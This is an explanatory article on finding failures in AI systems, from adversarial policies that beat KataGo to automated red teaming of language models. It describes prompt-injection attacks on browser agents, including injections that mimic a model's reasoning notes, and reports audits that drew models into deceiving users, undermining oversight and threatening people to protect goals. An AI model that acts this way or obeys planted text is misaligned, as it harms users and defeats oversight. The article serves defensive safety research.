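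The adversary playing the blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. In sumo, where a player who lies down loses immediately, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three sumo victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of its games against the other two, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

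Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims would lose to any unfamiliar opponent by having them play against a robot that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both robots won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so the adversary's particular pose must matter there. This explanation works less well for the penalty shoot-out, where the two robots won up to half of their games.

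In a second, more revealing test, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the inputs that normally give the blocker's position, so the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner makes the runner worse, but hiding the adversary makes the runner almost unbeatable. This means the adversary won because seeing it affected the runner's policy, not because it was physically in the way. Neither version of the runner is better overall, since the one that sees its opponent does better against the ordinary blocker and the one that doesn't does better against the adversary.

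Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the victim's input. The attack worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots, where the opponent's position takes up 15 input numbers, than in sumo between humanoid robots, where it takes up 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input size.

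These victims were far from perfect, and small movement errors can make a walking robot fall. It was less clear that the method would work on a policy that plays better than any human, in a game where a single slightly odd move rarely matters.

### Go and tree search

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo. Understanding their attack requires only a few rules of Go. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each side then scores one point for each of its stones on the board and each empty point surrounded only by its stones, and White gets 6.5 extra points for playing second.

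KataGo learned Go by self-play, searching ahead to choose each move. Training then adjusted its network so that the move probabilities matched the outcome of the search and the estimate of who was winning matched the result of the game. As the network improved, so did its searches, which gave it better examples to learn from.

Each visit in a search starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of:

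average value + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

The average value is how good the positions after this move have looked so far, p is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of earlier visits that continued from this position, n is the number of those that took this move, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move that the search visited most. The search uses the same formula for the opponent's turns, from the opponent's side, so it assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does, which is correct in self-play.

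### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues built their adversary from KataGo's training program, but replaced self-play with "victim-play", in which the adversary plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would train the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The search also had to change. An ordinary search would give the victim the replies that the adversary would choose, so it would miss moves that work only because the victim answers them badly. The modified search picks the adversary's moves much as before, but on the victim's turns it samples a move from the probabilities given by the victim's network. This is why the attack needs gray-box access.

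Suppose a trap wins the game if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends. A search that assumes a good defence gives the trap a value of about −1 and soon stops exploring it. If the victim's network gives a 98% probability to ignoring the trap, the modified search gives the trap a value of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

This models a victim that plays without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. Wang and colleagues also built an exact version, which runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, choosing one move could take around 2.5 million visits, so they trained with the simpler version. That version causes some mistakes. In four of ten losses they examined, the adversary could have captured the decisive group but let it escape, in some cases because its search had predicted that the victim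 wouldn't defend.

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar search at about the same time to approximate the best response to a policy. Their method also covers games with hidden information, such as poker, where the search has to guess the opponent's cards. It can base these guesses on the opponent's policy. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a queen, and bets 90% of the time with a king and 30% with a queen. After a bet, the probability of a king is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, so the search should assume a king in three quarters of its visits to that position.

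The model of the opponent doesn't have to be exact for the result to be valid. An attacker who can see only the opponent's moves, not its probabilities, can train a second network to imitate it and search with that. A poor imitation will probably produce a weaker adversary, but whatever it wins against the real opponent is still a lower bound on exploitability. The same is true of an adversary trained with the low-compute search that Wang and colleagues used.

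### From random play to a superhuman victim

The adversary's network starts with random weights because an attacker with gray-box access can't copy the victim's. Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would lead to unusual strategies instead of a slightly stronger ordinary player. But a player with random weights never beats KataGo, so it has no wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspected that this had gone wrong in their chess experiment.

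The adversary can learn something about Go even from games it loses, because KataGo's training program also has the network predict details such as which player will own each point at the end. To help it further, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a sequence of victims that become harder to beat. The weak victims at the start came from snapshots that KataGo's developers had published from throughout the network's training.

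The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. In the first 11, the adversary played successively later snapshots of KataGo without search. In the rest, it played the final network with increasing amounts of search, from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary advanced to the next stage once it won more than half of its games, or more than three quarters in the later stages. Its network stayed small throughout. KataGo's final network needs almost 50 times as much computation to evaluate a position, so a larger network can't explain the adversary's wins.

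### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo victims that played without search, which is roughly the level of a weak professional. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo by claiming one corner of the board and scattering a few stones over the large area that KataGo controls. A human player would call the scattered stones dead, meaning that their owner can't save them from capture. KataGo then passes, as if it had already won, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The computer rules used in the experiment leave the scattered stones on the board, so the empty points around them don't belong to KataGo alone and score nothing. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full.

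In a sample of 250 games against the adversary, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo hadn't learned to judge them because they look so different from positions in the games it plays against itself.

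In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online forum discussion of the research, several Go players objected that KataGo lost on a technicality. They said it would have won under human rules, which don't count dead stones. Some added that KataGo's developers had built it for people to play against, so passing in a decided position might even be desirable.

Part of this objection is mistaken, because passing was a blunder by the standard KataGo was trained to meet. KataGo trained under many sets of rules, including the set used in the experiment, and its network receives the current rules as an input. Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass more readily against humans. One of them replied in the discussion that the victim would have lost the sample games under every set of area-scoring rules (those that count both stones and surrounded points)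 that KataGo has supported.

A commenter argued that such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn from, and that a little search fixes the problem. The results support the second claim. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games to this adversary, but 88% when the adversary used an exact model of its opponent, which takes more compute. With 32 visits, KataGo was safe. People seldom run KataGo with so little search, so the network flaw behind the passing attack is real but has little practical importance.

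### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues looked for other weaknesses in KataGo by stopping it from passing while the result could still change and training a new adversary against this version. The adversary won 95.7% of its games with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. It won 97.3% against the original KataGo at the same setting, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the ban on passing.

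This attack has nothing to do with how the game is scored. The adversary captures a large group of stones, which would decide the game under any rules. It usually proceeds in four steps:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in one part of the board, where it appears to be dead.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
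4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it.

In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started the encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape.

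During most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the ring has been beyond saving for some time. In games that KataGo lost, Wang and colleagues found that the capture came about 6 moves after its last chance to avoid defeat when it used relatively little search, and about 8 moves after when it used 10 million visits. This delay helps explain why searching ahead isn't enough. Unless the search follows the right line all the way to the capture, it relies on the network's incorrect estimate of the position it has reached.

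David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the ring shape itself causes the problem. Groups in Go usually branch like a tree and rarely form a loop. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point, and didn't affect the best next move or which groups would survive. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is strong evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't fully explain how the error arises inside the network.

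After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating victims without search by surrounding large groups that had few liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the strategy almost never worked against victims using 4,096 visits. Attacking rings became its main method at around 270 million steps, but it didn't beat victims with deep search until nearly 500 million, once it had learned to set traps that took longer to close. If the curriculum had been shorter, researchers might have concluded that search made KataGo safe. But the finished adversary still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits.

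Wang and colleagues report that the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of its Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits was between a top-300 human player and slightly better than the best human player. AlphaZero's defeats also depended on how the computer counted dead stones, so the cyclic attack is clearer evidence that a superhuman Go program can have a serious flaw.

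### Beaten by beginners

Both adversaries lose to amateurs, which confirms that they win by exploiting weaknesses in KataGo and not by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the cyclic adversary on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The test was imperfect because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies even when the opponent was human, so it often planned for the wrong moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversaries also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. For example, as the passing adversary trained, it kept winning nearly every game against the newest KataGo network, but its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to around 22%. If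 it had been winning through general skill at Go, it would have won more often against the weaker network than against the newest one.

A trained opponent is good at finding one flaw but not at finding all of them. It is rewarded only for winning, so once one method works reliably, the reward does little to push it toward another. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after they had blocked the passing one.

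### What the attack costs

Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That is roughly 2,200 days on a single V100, a processor common in machine learning, or 74 days on thirty of them. The attack's success might seem to show only that enough computing power can beat anything. At the same share, attacking a system that cost $100 million to train would cost $14 million.

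There is no reason to expect this share to be the same for every attack, however. The robot adversaries trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims, and the passing adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's computation. The cyclic adversary's 14% was also more than an attacker needs. An earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one that had used 4.7% won 65%. Most of the computation went into running KataGo with deep search during the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary played about a million training games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo.

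The training is also needed mainly to discover the attack. People have since learned to carry out the cyclic attack by hand, and it works on other Go programs too, so later attackers don't have to repeat the training. A developer is better able to do this training than most attackers, because adding 14% to a training budget may be acceptable if it reveals a flaw like this one. Developers can't rely on ordinary use to find such flaws. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

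### Legal moves that force illegal replies

Some policies fail so easily that an attacker doesn't need to train anything. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied small networks, similar to language models, that read a chess game as a list of moves and predict the next one. The networks have to infer the rules of chess from example games. The adversary plays White, may make only legal moves, and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal one. Everyone would count an illegal move as a failure, but people could disagree about whether a lost game of Go is one.

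The strongest attack searches just one move ahead. For each of White's legal moves, it finds the highest probability the network gives to any illegal reply. It then plays the move with the highest such probability and repeats the process on the next turn.

One network was trained on 10 million games of random legal moves. It eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the network rated most likely, in 67% when White played at random, and in 97% when White used the attack. Across all 12 networks trained on random games, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of games. Networks trained on real games could look much safer in a casual test. One trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of games against random play. Even so, Balogh and Jelasity found that none of their 24 networks had learned to play only legal moves.

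These networks are tiny by current standards, and knowing the rules is much easier than playing well. The attack also depends on the network's probabilities showing signs of a failure one move before it happens. KataGo's probabilities show no such signs while the ring is forming, so an attacker who looked only one move ahead would have no reason to start building the trap.

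## How are language models searched for failures?

A search for failures in a language model needs a judge as well as an attacker, because a simple rule can detect a simulated car crash but not a harmful chatbot answer. There are also far more possible tests, since a test can be any text, a long conversation, or a web page that the model reads during a task.

### Attacker, target and judge

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In automated red teaming, other models do most of this work, usually by repeating four steps:

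1. An attacker model writes an input.
2. The target, which is the model under test, replies to the input or, if it has tools, acts on it.
3. A judge scores the result. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions, though an ordinary program can check for some kinds of failure.
4. The score, and often the target's full reply, guides the attacker's next input.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the fourth step helps. With the same number of queries to the target, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

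An attacker can also learn from many such searches through reinforcement learning. One general way to write its objective is to maximize the average of:

J(x, y) + λN(x) − βU(x)

Here x is the attacker's input and y is the target's response. J is the judge's score, N measures how novel the input is, and U measures how unnatural its wording is. The constants λ and β weight novelty and naturalness. Many systems replace the last two terms with filters or other methods, but they still have to deal with repetitive and unnaturally worded inputs.

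Without the judge's score, the attacker would earn its reward by writing varied, fluent and harmless text.

Without the novelty bonus, the attacker tends to stick to one method, as the adversaries trained against KataGo did. If one attack works 90% of the time and a completely different one works 85% of the time, the attacker gets the highest average score by using only the first. Let N(x) be −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, so that rarer inputs get a larger bonus. With λ = 0.1, the attacker then does best by using the first attack 62% of the time and the second 38%. This version of N counts two paraphrases as different attacks, so a designer may prefer to measure similarity in wording or meaning.

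When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often ended up with a narrow class of attacks. They solved this problem by training the attacker against many targets with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine targets, attacks that worked on one target didn't always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

The penalty for unnatural text is commonly based on how improbable the text is according to an ordinary language model. Without the penalty, the attacker may drift towards strings that no ordinary user would type, some of which rank highly only because the judge scores them wrongly. But the penalty can also hide real flaws, because a determined attacker can type gibberish. It is most useful when the developer wants to find failures that ordinary users might run into.

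A search for deliberate attacks is more useful when it restricts what the attacker can change. Wallace and colleagues give no reward for an attack that edits text a real attacker couldn't reach. They also reject jailbreaks in which the attacker supplies the harmful content and only asks the target to translate it, since a user would learn nothing new from the answer.

### From model-written tests to archives

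Perez and colleagues (2022) popularized the basic approach, in which one language model writes test inputs for another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rainbow Teaming* that this approach forces a steep trade-off between how often the attacks succeed and how varied they are. They use a quality-diversity search, like the one that found weaknesses in the football policy TiZero, but their archive holds prompts instead of positions on a pitch.

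The archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. In each iteration, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells that still hold weak attacks. A model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The program then keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

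Samvelyan and colleagues use comparisons because a judge that gives marks out of ten can't recognize an improvement once a prompt has scored ten. Language models' judgments also tend to match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, as judged by GPT-4, and 98% did so from two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one kind of harm is evidently a good starting point for another. Samvelyan reports that the method helped to test and improve the safety of Llama 3.

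These models are old, so the percentages aren't estimates for current ones. Like the results of any guided search, they also don't measure failure rates in normal use. The search targets only the ten listed kinds of harm, so it could miss others.

### Investigators and auditors

An investigator is a model trained to find inputs that make a language model produce a described behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), the research organization Transluce trained investigators first by imitation, using material derived from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and then through several rounds of further training. The behaviours included false statements and first-person accounts of psychological problems, such as compulsive skin picking. In one test on accounts of psychological problems, an investigator trained only by imitation reached a success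 rate of 75.5% within 25 attempts per behaviour.

Success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. An input that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts. A success rate measured over 25 attempts can therefore be high even if the target nearly always behaves well, and it is not comparable to a rate for single attempts.

An auditor can explore a much wider range of behaviour by holding a long conversation with the target. The AI company Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025. A researcher gives it a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. The auditor model invents a scenario, writes the target's background instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge then rates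 the transcript on several scales from 0 to 1.

In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The auditor got them to deceive users, undermine human oversight and cooperate with misuse. It also got models to report wrongdoing to outsiders, which not everyone would call a failure.

Petri's auditor can do some things that a normal user can't. According to Anthropic, it can write the beginning of the target's reply and let the target continue from there. A failure that occurs only after such an opening is weaker evidence of how the target behaves in ordinary conversations.

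The target may also recognize a simulated scenario as a test and behave differently. To address this, Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and surrounding software from its real deployment. This version also connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that its results don't depend on a company that sells models. Petri's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds.

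*AuditBench* (2026) uses target models with known hidden behaviours, so researchers can count what an audit misses. They can't do this with an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines each target 16 times with each set of tools. Some tools only send the target unusual inputs, while others read or alter the activity inside its network. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident.

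### Agents that read untrusted text

A model that browses the web or reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker used against the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf.

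The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to plant successful injections. Before committing to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and repeats the process several times. The record gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

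In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker can make the agent carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human red teaming nor outside reports.

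OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that still work, and in December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a version trained this way. Engineers also study records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, which they may fix by changing monitoring, safety instructions or other parts of the system. When OpenAI sees a new technique in real use, it can have the attacker imitate that technique and put the results through the same process. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

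OpenAI published more figures in July 2026 for GPT-Red, an attacker that covers many kinds of agent. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They trained the attacker and its targets together, in the following way:

1. The program takes an ordinary task, such as answering a question from web pages, and pauses the target before it reads a certain page, email or file.
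2. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the target to leak private data, and may edit only that item.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the target, within a limit, and submits one attack.
4. The target reads the submitted attack and carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal within the rules, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

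The drafts' results don't count towards the reward, so the attacker gains little from a draft that worked once by luck. The target also earns reward for finishing its task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the system with human red teamers on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red teamers did in 13%. GPT-Red's training doesn't explain the whole gap, because Wallace and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 given a single attempt did about as well as the people, and much better when it could test its drafts on the target. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

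GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside its training scenarios. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of this setup. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Automated search also found a class of injection that imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so that the model treats planted claims as its own conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes a team member who compares it to telling someone they have already checked a wrong sum. A separate research group found the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the idea that automated search finds flaws outside attackers could also discover.

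OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red internal. It reports that injections with false reasoning notes worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be lower, since injections probably never work in some scenarios, but a small failure rate does not make a model safe from attackers who can keep trying.

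### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

The same problem arises without a skilled attacker if enough people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 queries without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

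Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its probability of causing a failure, which they call the elicitation probability. A language model's replies vary, so a query that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries. The elicitation probability corresponds to f(x), the probability that the racing car crashes on track x.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

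−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The tester estimates the constants C and k from the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities in a small test. The tester measures the elicitation probability p of each query, keeps the ten highest, and converts them into scores, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The formula implies that ψ rises linearly with ln n, so the tester fits a straight line to the ten scores and extends it to the size of the deployment. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, allows three general shapes for such a tail, and fitting a straight line assumes the one called Gumbel.

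In the following example, C is 40 and k is 0.301, so −ln Q(n) halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

If the model answers each query once, a test with 1,000 queries has only about a 4% chance of showing a failure, while a deployment with 100,000 queries has about a 99% chance of producing one. The developer could predict this from the tail of the small test, even though every answer in it was harmless.

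Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, that figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

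Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, then the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny, because the experiment measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing the key information, forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

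The method also worked for forecasting harmful choices that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

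These forecasts all assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption, and ordinary users who find a new use for the model may break it too. The experiments also reached only about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go far beyond what anyone has checked.

A trained attacker has different weaknesses. It can find a dangerous input that would hardly ever come up in use, or miss a common one because it searched in the wrong place. The two methods can also be used together. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap attacker or fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the right attacker 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always choosing the same one, but this rose to 79% when the two attackers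 differed greatly.

### When the judge is wrong

Even a good judge can give misleading results when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attempts cause a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless results | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. A developer who counted every alarm as a failure would put the failure rate at 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the judge would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless results.

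The same judge would do very well in a test where most attacks succeed. If 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts caused real failures, 8,100 of its 8,110 alarms would be correct. A judge that looks reliable on a collection of successful jailbreaks may therefore be useless for finding rare failures.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's. Another judge with the same error rates would then leave about eight real failures and one false alarm. Two language models may misread the same answers, so it is safer to have people read the 109 flagged transcripts. Neither check would find the failure that the first judge missed, which is among the almost 10,000 unflagged results.

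Searching makes these errors more common, because an attacker rewarded by the judge is also rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Even a simple checking program can be exploited this way. In one test by Wallace and colleagues, the target was told not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Samvelyan and colleagues reduce the problem by using one judge to guide the search and two other models to measure the final success rate. An attack that exploits a quirk of the first judge is then less likely to count as a success.

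People also disagree about which answers are harmful. When Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, and Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text, agreed with them 78% of the time. Both models agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other, but whether some responses count as failures depends on who judges them.

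More precise criteria can reduce the disagreement. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that judges often accept answers that look like detailed instructions but contain nothing usable. Its method breaks a harmful request into at most five smaller, weighted questions. It then removes irrelevant sentences from the answer, scores how well the rest addresses each question, and combines the scores.

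JADES agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 400 question-answer pairs when the only options were success and failure. Agreement fell to 86.3% with a third option for partial success. Chu and colleagues then rescored several well-known jailbreak methods. One method's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from the reported 93% to 69%. For every method they tested, at most a quarter of the successes gave the attacker a complete answer.

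These results suggest that earlier studies overstated how useful many jailbreaks were to an attacker, though the models involved are now old. The same team created JADES and the 400 test pairs, so an independent test might show less agreement. An error rate of 1.5% is also high when failures are rare. If JADES wrongly flagged harmless results that often, it would raise about 150 false alarms in the example with 10,000 attempts.

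A judge's overall agreement rate can also hide a consistent mistake. A judge could miss every attack of one type and still be right 95% of the time if that type made up 5% of the test. The benchmark organization MLCommons recommends checking judges separately on each type of attack.

When the model is an agent, a program can often check its actions directly. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a simulated workplace in which fixed rules determine whether an action takes effect. The harmful action requires identifiers that appear only in the workplace's messages, so a model can't take it without first reading the relevant facts. The rules can confirm that the model sent a message, but they can't determine whether the message was a threat, so the study used a language model judge for that. Three of the five disagreements about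 the judge's verdicts involved a polite request that it had counted as a threat.

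## How does a flaw become usable by people with little skill?

A successful search gives the tester a record of failures, such as a list of starting positions or the moves of a lost game. Few people could use that record to make the policy fail again. Someone first has to turn it into a procedure, which takes up to six steps.

| Step | Skill it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Running the same system with the same settings | Anyone with a copy, once the finder publishes the record |
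| Understand its cause | Knowledge of the task, and patience for controlled tests | Experts in the task, or the developer |
| Reduce it to a rule | Explaining the trick in terms people already know | Experts who can teach |
| Make the rule tolerate variation | Practice against a victim that replies differently each time | Early users |
| Carry it to other systems | Access to those systems | Their ordinary users |
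| Pass it on | Writing, filming or programming | One person, for everyone else |

Once someone has done one of these steps, later users don't have to repeat it, so using a flaw can take much less skill than finding it did. A ready-made tool can also replace the middle steps. For example, a beginner who copied the cyclic adversary's moves onto the board would beat the version of KataGo that the adversary trained against in nearly every game, without understanding the moves.

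### From a lost game to a rule

Wang and colleagues made the first step easy by publishing their code and many of their game records. David Wu, KataGo's creator, confirmed both the passing and cyclic attacks himself, and many other people in computer Go confirmed the cyclic one.

Wu, KataGo's developer, also did much of the second step. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread begun by RobertJasiek, he recalls testing three other Go programs in about 2020 or 2021, when the trouble with rings first came to light, and finding that they all misjudged rings in the same way. So he knew of the flaw well before anyone had an exploit. It didn't seem urgent, since he estimates that a large ring that isn't already safe turns up in fewer than one game in a thousand, and nobody yet knew how to make KataGo build one on demand.

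Wu traced the errors to the ring shape by editing positions one feature at a time. Breaking the ring removed the errors, even when the small group inside was still trapped.

He proposes a mechanism in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. On a ring, the total comes back to where it started and goes round again, so the network might count 16 or 24 liberties for a group that has 8, and therefore not defend it.

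Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. It can't be the whole explanation, because cyclic attacks also beat a Go program whose network doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained that program, which plays at a professional level, on a vision transformer for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). An attacker can exploit the flaw without knowing its cause, as long as they know when KataGo misjudges a group.

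Ordinary players began the third step themselves. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, one participant studied the published positions and concluded that a player only had to surround KataGo's ring from the inside and the outside, because KataGo wouldn't defend it. When asked whether it was that easy, the participant conceded that getting KataGo to form the ring was another question. Someone else suggested giving KataGo dead groups to surround, tried this, and captured an enormous group, but lost the game because they had neglected the rest of the board.

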